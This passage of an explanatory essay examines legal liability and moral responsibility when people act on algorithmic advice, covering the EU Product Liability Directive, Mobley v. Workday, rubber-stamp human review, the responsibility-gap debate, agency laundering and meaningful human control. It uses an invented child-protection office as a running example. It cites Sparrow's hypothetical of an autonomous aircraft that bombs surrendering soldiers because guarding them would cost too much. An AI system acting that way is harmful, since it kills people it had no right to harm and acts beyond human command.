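The plaintiffs in Florida needed years of litigation and expert witnesses to show how Tesla's software had behaved. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes such proof easier for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless.

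Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive requires courts to presume the defect or the causal link in some cases. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court must presume the causal link if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

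Another rule seems written with AI in mind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, the injured person only has to show that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

If a company had supplied the tool commercially, the presumptions would help the seven-year-old's parents with some parts of their claim. The directive covers injuries such as a broken arm, and if the company refused to disclose how the tool had produced a 9, the court would presume a defect. But the injury came through the worker's choice, and a broken arm is not typical of a faulty risk score as a burn is of a faulty battery. The parents would have to show that the low score probably changed what the worker did. A one-in-13 chance that it did would be too low, even if the software were complex.

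Unlike the Florida court, the directive does not let a manufacturer pay the victim less because a third party's act contributed to the damage, although the manufacturer may recover a share from that party afterwards. On the Florida facts, a manufacturer liable under the directive would owe the bystanders all $129 million in compensation instead of a third. It would owe no punitive damages, because the directive provides only for compensation. A driver's own fault could still reduce the driver's own claim.

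### Vendors who take part in the decision

Discrimination law connects the questions of who made a decision and who is at fault, because a company that supplies a tool may be liable only if it had a part in the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, a company that sells systems for managing staff. Every employer rejected him. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he claimed that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers, not Workday, make the hiring decisions.

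In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the main claims go ahead. She reasoned that if employers had delegated to the software a job that people used to do, rejecting some applicants and passing others on, Workday could be the employers' agent and liable along with them. She distinguished this from a program that only sorts applications by rules the employer has set. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated, and in 2024 Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

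Like SCHUFA, Workday had described itself as a supplier of information, but both courts looked at what the software did. In the SCHUFA case, the score counted as a decision because banks followed it. On Mobley's account, by contrast, Workday's software took part in the decision because employers had handed it some of the work, even if a recruiter later chose among the applicants it passed on. One rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, which suggests that no recruiter had read the application.

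Colorado's new law requires this sharing of liability. In a discrimination suit over a decision that a tool materially influenced, the court must divide fault between the tool's developer and the organisation that used it. The developer is liable only if the organisation used the tool as the developer intended or advertised. A contract can't make one party pay for the other's discrimination. The organisation's use of a tool is also not a defence.

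Those rules cover discrimination, not injuries like the child's. If they did apply to the invented office, the manager would answer, as part of the office, for setting the threshold at 15, and the developers would answer for choosing which records to count. The statute divides fault between organisations but not between a manager and a worker in the same organisation.

### A person in the loop on paper

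Laws that apply only to solely automated decisions give organisations a reason to add a person who just rubber-stamps the results of an otherwise fully automatic system. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls this quasi-automation. Because a person formally makes the decision, those laws no longer apply, and that person becomes liable for results they barely controlled. Wagner traces the problem to laws that regulate either people or machines and ignore the combination.

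One of Wagner's examples is border control, where software compares airline passenger records with other data to estimate who may be a criminal. In theory, officers are free to ignore its results. But a guard has about 12 seconds per traveller, according to the EU's border agency, and police also use searches to check whether the software is targeting the right people, which gives them a reason to follow every lead. Wagner claims that an officer would hardly ever ignore a lead, but he bases this on conversations with people who know the work, which are weaker evidence than a trial.

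Studies that Wagner cites found that the driver of a self-driving car needs about 10 seconds to take back basic control after letting the car drive, and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately. Wagner argues that the driver is there partly to reassure the public and to provide someone to hold liable. The aftermath of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits that description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Uber's choices limited the operator's control, but an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact.

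Four years after Wagner's article, the SCHUFA judgment closed part of this gap by letting a score count as a decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal. California's requirements for human reviewers address the same problem. A gap remains wherever an organisation can show that its staff spend some time on each case, since a worker can read every report and still defer to the algorithm.

In a 2022 article, Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. Second, because a human overseer looks like a safeguard, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty tools, and they shift blame for bad results from agencies and developers to front-line staff. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify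 using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

The evidence on human review is more mixed than this suggests. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail court made poor overrides, which supports Green, but the Dane County judge did better than the algorithm would have. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Those workers could read the allegations and look up the family's records themselves. Human review succeeded in one office and failed in another, so Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement fits the evidence better than a general rule for or against review.

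There is also a reason to have human review even if it does not make decisions more accurate. A person who gets an unfavourable decision may want to explain something the records leave out, and someone has to be able to listen and change the result. Review on request, which the GDPR and Colorado's law both provide for, is easier to do well than having a person sign off on every case, because the reviewer sees fewer cases and each comes with new information from the person who objects.

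That kind of review would not have helped the seven-year-old. People ask for a review when they know a decision has gone against them. The invented office sent no refusal when it closed the report, and the child was in no position to object. The teacher might have asked why nobody visited, but the review rights described here don't cover the person who made the report. The office itself would have to provide a safeguard for closed reports, for example by having a second worker read a random sample of them without seeing the score.

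## Moral responsibility when a person follows an algorithm

A court can order a company to pay for a child's broken arm without finding that anyone behaved badly. The parents may still want to know whether somebody did wrong and who will explain why nobody visited. These are questions of moral responsibility, and an algorithm makes them harder to answer because nobody in the office chose its output.

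### The responsibility-gap argument

The best-known argument that there may be nobody to blame concerns machines that act by themselves. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people assign blame for ordinary products. If a candle burns a house down while the owner is using it properly, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Users learn how a product will behave from its instructions, written or understood, and this gives them control over it.

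Nobody can write such instructions for a machine that keeps learning after its sale. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but the system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors.

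Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, knowing that they have surrendered, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Sparrow asks whether to try the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine for this war crime, and finds a serious objection to each. The argument that Matthias and Sparrow share has five premises:

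1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who use a learning system cannot control or foresee its particular outputs.
3. The people who made it cannot do so either.
4. The system itself cannot bear blame.
5. For some of the harms that follow, someone ought to be to blame.

If all five are true, there are some harms for which someone should be responsible but no one is. Sparrow supports the premise about the system by arguing that it makes sense to blame only something we could punish, and that we can punish only something that can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy, so destroying the aircraft would not punish it.

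Matthias thinks modern societies cannot do without learning machines and so must change how they assign responsibility. But Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. A 1979 IBM slide contains a similar argument about business, that a computer "can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze discusses the slide in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA.

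### Control through the decision to use a system

Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders can control whether autonomous weapons do harm, and can be morally responsible for that harm because they are in command. An officer who decides whether, where and for how long to use a weapon can prevent it from doing harm by not launching it. The manager of the invented child-protection office has similar control. The manager does not choose any family's score, but did choose the threshold of 15 and could remove the advice from the screen.

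Sparrow had considered a version of this answer. Armies already hold an officer responsible if an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, and would like to treat autonomous weapons the same way. But a shell does not choose its target, and Sparrow thinks the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the result. Sparrow compares such weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough to act outside their officers' control but too young to bear full responsibility.

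The comparison with child soldiers seems to help Himmelreich at least as much as Sparrow. Most people would blame an officer who sent children into battle for the resulting deaths, even if the officer controlled none of the shots. Sparrow could reply that sending children to fight is wrong in itself, whereas an officer may decide carefully to use a machine. But then the officer's responsibility depends on how carefully they made that decision, which they did control.

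Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is how to build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

### Foreseeing that some errors will happen

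A manufacturer might know that 97 percent of its elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance. Matthias argues that this knowledge doesn't help assign responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator won't make an error. The premise about foresight therefore requires people to foresee the specific error, not just that some errors will occur.

A person can be negligent without being able to foresee the particular harm. A driver who speeds past a school cannot know which child will run into the road, or whether any will, but is still to blame if the car hits one. Medical ethicists build this principle into their definitions. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, lack of control excuses people only if it did not result from their own recklessness, and lack of understanding only if it did not result from their negligence. *Ethics of AI in Medicine*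 uses the term "culpable ignorance" for cases in which someone should have known better.

In the hypothetical office, three of the 70 reports that the tool advises closing concern a child in danger. The manager can estimate that number from past records without knowing which three. If one of those children gets hurt and the manager never made that estimate, or never told the workers that the tool leaves out the new allegation, the manager is to blame for negligence, even though nobody could have predicted that child's score.

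Foreseeing a harm doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy, though. A surgeon knows that a few patients will die from a well-performed operation, but is not to blame for those deaths if the operation was worth the risk. Suppose the office had tested the tool against its workers' own choices, explained its limits to them, and reviewed a sample of the closed reports. Three children could still be in danger without anyone having done anything wrong.

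### Harms for which nobody is to blame

Even defenders of the gap argument accept that some harms are nobody's fault. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Sparrow accepts that such accidents also happen in war, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

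Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that the responsibility gaps autonomous systems create need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne is probably right about the word, since "gap" suggests that something that should be there is missing. But the meaning of the word does not tell us whether anything is missing after a careful office makes a mistake.

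The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. Human decisions are often opaque too, as when a doctor has an unconscious bias, and people still hold doctors responsible. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, points out that this reply works only for some kinds of responsibility. Giubilini uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but he should apologise to the family and explain what happened. By contrast, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that happened to be behind it owes no explanation.

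Maximilian Kiener, whose account Giubilini adopts, holds that people are answerable for a harm if they had a duty to prevent it and their action helped to cause it, even if they are not to blame. The two cases differ because drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people, but nobody has a duty to check for vases behind doors.

The office in the invented example had a duty to protect the child, so it has to answer to the parents however careful it was. Sparrow wants a responsible person partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted as they did. Answerability meets that need, but it does not meet another need Sparrow raises, which is to prosecute someone for a war crime. The gap argument is therefore strongest where a harm calls for punishment, and much weaker where an office makes an honest mistake.

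Goetze, in the Blog of the APA, thinks that the people who build and use a system should take responsibility for its decisions without waiting for proof of fault, as parents take responsibility when their child misbehaves. Goetze thinks they should explain the system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and correct them, and replace the system if they can't explain its decisions.

### Whose decision it is when a tool gives advice

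The worker in the invented office made the final decision, but Sparrow pointed out that having a person decide does not settle every question of responsibility. A fighter pilot may decide whether to fire while relying completely on software that has marked another aircraft as hostile. If the software is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible.

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) also asks whether a decision made on an algorithm's advice is really the user's own. Zeiser calls a decision attributable to someone if it reflects that person's values. A recruiter named Susan, for example, might want a diverse team, respect hard work and distrust workaholics. Her choice expresses those values if she reads every application herself. But if she follows a program's ranking of the candidates without knowing how it weighs work experience against education, her choice partly expresses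 values that somebody else built into the program.

According to Zeiser, a decision is less the user's own if the tool relies on value judgments that strongly influence the result and that the user has not endorsed. Happening to share those values is not enough, because the choice expresses them as the user's own only if the user knows what they are.

The manager's threshold in the invented office is a value judgment of this kind, since it determines how much risk the office accepts before it advises a visit. A worker who doesn't know this may read the advice to close a report as a finding that the child is safe, and so apply the manager's view of acceptable risk without realising it.

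Zeiser considers several remedies, none of them complete. Developers can try to show users which values a tool relies on, but common methods of explanation don't reveal them. A heat map on a scan shows which area influenced the result, but the doctor still has to work out whether that area should have mattered. Baum and colleagues (2022) distinguish between disagreeing with a tool about the facts and disagreeing about which facts are reasons for a decision. Zeiser thinks disagreements about values are the greater threat to ownership of a decision, because a tool can get every fact right and still weigh the facts in a way the user would reject.

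An office could also let users adjust the tool to their own values. In child protection, though, two families with identical records would then get different advice depending on who was on duty. Or the tool could give a score without a recommendation, which leaves more of the judgment to the worker, but somebody has still made value judgments about what to predict and which records to use. In some tools, these values are almost impossible to identify. One system for breast cancer recommends the treatment that other doctors would probably have chosen, so it repeats their judgments without their reasons.

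One objection is that relying on a tool is itself a choice that the user owns. People often rely on scientists and witnesses, and a patient who takes a surgeon's advice has still decided to have the operation. Zeiser accepts that some reliance is unavoidable and treats ownership as a matter of degree. Zeiser also remarks that how carefully people check their facts reveals a lot about them, which supports the objection. If Susan accepts a ranking without looking at the applications, we learn something about her as a recruiter.

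Both views can be right, because they are about different choices. Susan is responsible for her decision to rely on the ranking, but not for the weight that the ranking gives to a degree. How far this excuses her depends on whether she could have found out about the weights and whether she was free to ignore the program. If her employer insisted that she follow it, she hardly chose to rely on it either. *The decision no one authored*, a self-published paper, adds that a company can always name the recruiter who made the choice, but that the recruiter may have no assessment of the candidate that she could explain.

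### Following a tool that is usually right

In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) imagine a clinician who fundamentally disagrees with a system's recommendation but follows it because, in her experience, the system has always been right. The patient suffers harm, and Bleher and Braun ask whether it is fair to hold only the clinician accountable.

The answer depends on what she could have known about this case. Suppose the tool in the child-protection office gives the right advice on 95 of 100 reports, and the worker alone would be right on 85. They disagree on 18 reports, and the tool is right on 14 of those and the worker on four. Both are wrong on one other report.

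If the worker cannot tell the four from the 14, she should follow the tool every time, and will make five errors instead of 15. She is not to blame if one of the five harms a child. She still has to answer for it, and can explain, much as Giubilini's doctor does, that she used a tool that was better than her own judgment. Giubilini notes that Lang and colleagues object to this reply because using the more accurate tool may not have been enough to fulfil the doctor's duty, which might also have required more time with the patient.

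Under these conditions, a mistaken override would have been a worse choice than mistakenly following the tool. Suppose the tool had advised a visit, the worker had closed the report anyway, and the child had been hurt. The injury would be the same as if she had wrongly followed advice to close. But without a specific reason to disagree with the tool, she had only a four in 18 chance of being right, so she took a greater risk with the child. The override would have been just as poor a choice if the child had been safe.

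But people usually have some reason for overriding the tool. Suppose that in five of the 18 disagreements, the teacher or neighbour has reported something serious that the tool does not use, and the worker is right in four of these five.

| Policy | Errors per 100 reports |
|---|---|
| The worker decides alone | 15 |
| The worker always follows the tool | 5 |
| The worker follows the tool, except when she disagrees because of something serious that it leaves out | 2 |

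The tool's better record justifies relying on it in general, but not on a report where the worker knows something important that the tool leaves out, as she did with the seven-year-old's hunger and missing coat. If she understood that the score ignored them, the tool's 95 percent accuracy is a poor excuse for closing the report. If nobody had told her, she could reasonably have assumed that the score already included them, and more of the blame falls on whoever should have explained it. An override made for a good reason can also fail, as one of the five does here, but the worker would not be to blame, because overriding was the better choice given what she knew.

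A worker who clicks "close" or "investigate" as advised, without reading the reports, makes the same five errors as one who reads every report and always defers. She is at fault for her earlier decision to stop reading, because it meant she could no longer notice the reports on which she knew better than the algorithm. People similarly blame a drunken ship's captain for getting drunk, even if he could no longer steer when the ship hit the rocks. But if her manager gave her two minutes for each report, the manager was largely responsible for her not reading them.

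Even a worker who means to watch for exceptions may stop noticing them. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli et al., 2019) describes how people who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent, rely on it too much, or doubt themselves. With the invented numbers, a worker who acted on every disagreement would find that she had been wrong 14 times out of 18, and might learn to distrust all her objections, including the good ones. Matthias adds that a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information or works too fast to follow.

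Zerilli and colleagues therefore prefer that people and algorithms do complementary parts of the work. In the invented office, the worker could judge the new allegation before seeing any advice, and the tool could summarise the family's past.

### Blame in the wrong place

A worker who has little real control over a decision but whose name is on it may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) explains that in Elish's version, people absorb the blame and so protect the system around them. The Tempe operator only partly fits this description, because she could take control of the car.

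*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) argues that a similar injustice occurs in medicine. Companies that sell AI systems to hospitals say their products only inform clinicians, who make the final decision and so bear the responsibility by default. Smith and colleagues consider this unfair if the system influenced the clinician's judgment.

Blame can also miss someone who had a great deal of control. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by comparison with criminals who hide the source of illegal cash by mixing it with honest income. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it. To avoid a quarrel, the chair appoints a committee of people who want the same thing, and then tells the protesters that the committee decided. On their definition, people launder their agency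 if they

- are morally responsible for some area,
- make another person, process or tool a cause of what happens there,
- suggest that it is neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable,
- thereby hide how far they caused the results themselves, and
- as a consequence fail to account properly for those results.

A person launders responsibility only if they fail to account for their decision. A chair who believes in democratic government and so appoints a committee does not do this, even if everyone can predict the result, because the only decision the chair has to explain is the one to hold a vote.

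Rubel and colleagues describe a case in Houston, where the school district dismissed teachers based on EVAAS, a program that estimates a teacher's effect from pupils' test scores. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But progress is different from the teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find that teachers have only a small effect on such scores. The district told teachers that they were ineffective, when they needed an explanation of why it had chosen to judge them this way.

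Uber's app told drivers when it expected a shortage of cars and higher fares in an area. Drivers went there, and the shortage and higher fares disappeared. Uber's co-founder said that the market set such prices, although Uber had designed the system and sent the drivers.

Rubel and colleagues do not count the *Loomis* sentencing case as laundering, because the judge gave independent reasons for the sentence. They acknowledge that he might have made them up to fit the score, which would have hidden the tool's influence.

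The manager of the invented office would be laundering agency by telling the parents that the system had rated their child as low-risk. The tool produced a 9, but the manager decided that a 9 should lead to advice against a visit. The manager would give a proper account by saying, "I set the limit at 15 because we can visit only 30 families, and I knew we would miss some children." The manager could also launder agency through the worker by stressing that she had the last word, and would then be using her as a crumple zone.

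The responsibility-gap argument can be misused in the same way. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop and injures a small child. Rubel and colleagues suppose that the manufacturer sold the robot without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the company then says that nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn, it is using the supposed gap to avoid explaining why it didn't test the robot fully.

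### Who could answer for the decision

Offices can make it harder for people to evade responsibility for decisions made with an algorithm by making sure in advance that someone can answer for each decision. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for "meaningful human control". The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands the system well enough and is willing to take responsibility for it.

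Hunger is a reason to visit a child, but the tool in the invented office does not respond to it. The office as a whole can still meet the tracking condition if a worker reads each report and can act on it, but not if the software closes low-scoring reports before anyone sees them. The tracing condition could fail even though many people were involved, because the worker may understand the allegation but not the score, while the developers understand the score but know nothing about the threshold or the number of investigators.

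Zeiser finds the tracking condition ambiguous because it does not specify whether a system should respond to reasons that apply to everyone or to the user's own reasons. A tool could follow generally accepted moral standards and still leave the user with a decision that doesn't reflect her judgment.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) requires the person who oversees a system to have enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the role. The table applies these conditions to the worker.

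| Condition | The worker meets it if | If she does not, the inquiry should look at |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can order a visit against the advice, and an investigator is free to make it | The manager's rules and staffing |
| Access to knowledge | She has read the report and knows that the score leaves it out | Her training and the design of the screen |
| Self-control | She has the time and rest to think about the report | The workload |
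| Suitable intentions | She is trying to protect children and not just to clear the queue | Her own attitude, and whether the office rewards speed |

The worker who closed the seven-year-old's report had read it and had the authority to open it. The inquiry still has to find out whether she knew what the score left out, and how many other reports were waiting that morning. If she knew and had time to think, she deserves some of the blame. If she didn't know, the manager deserves more of it, because a one-line warning could have been put on the screen. Either way, the office owes the parents an explanation. The worker can tell them why she closed the report, but the manager has to explain why a score of 9 came with advice to close it.
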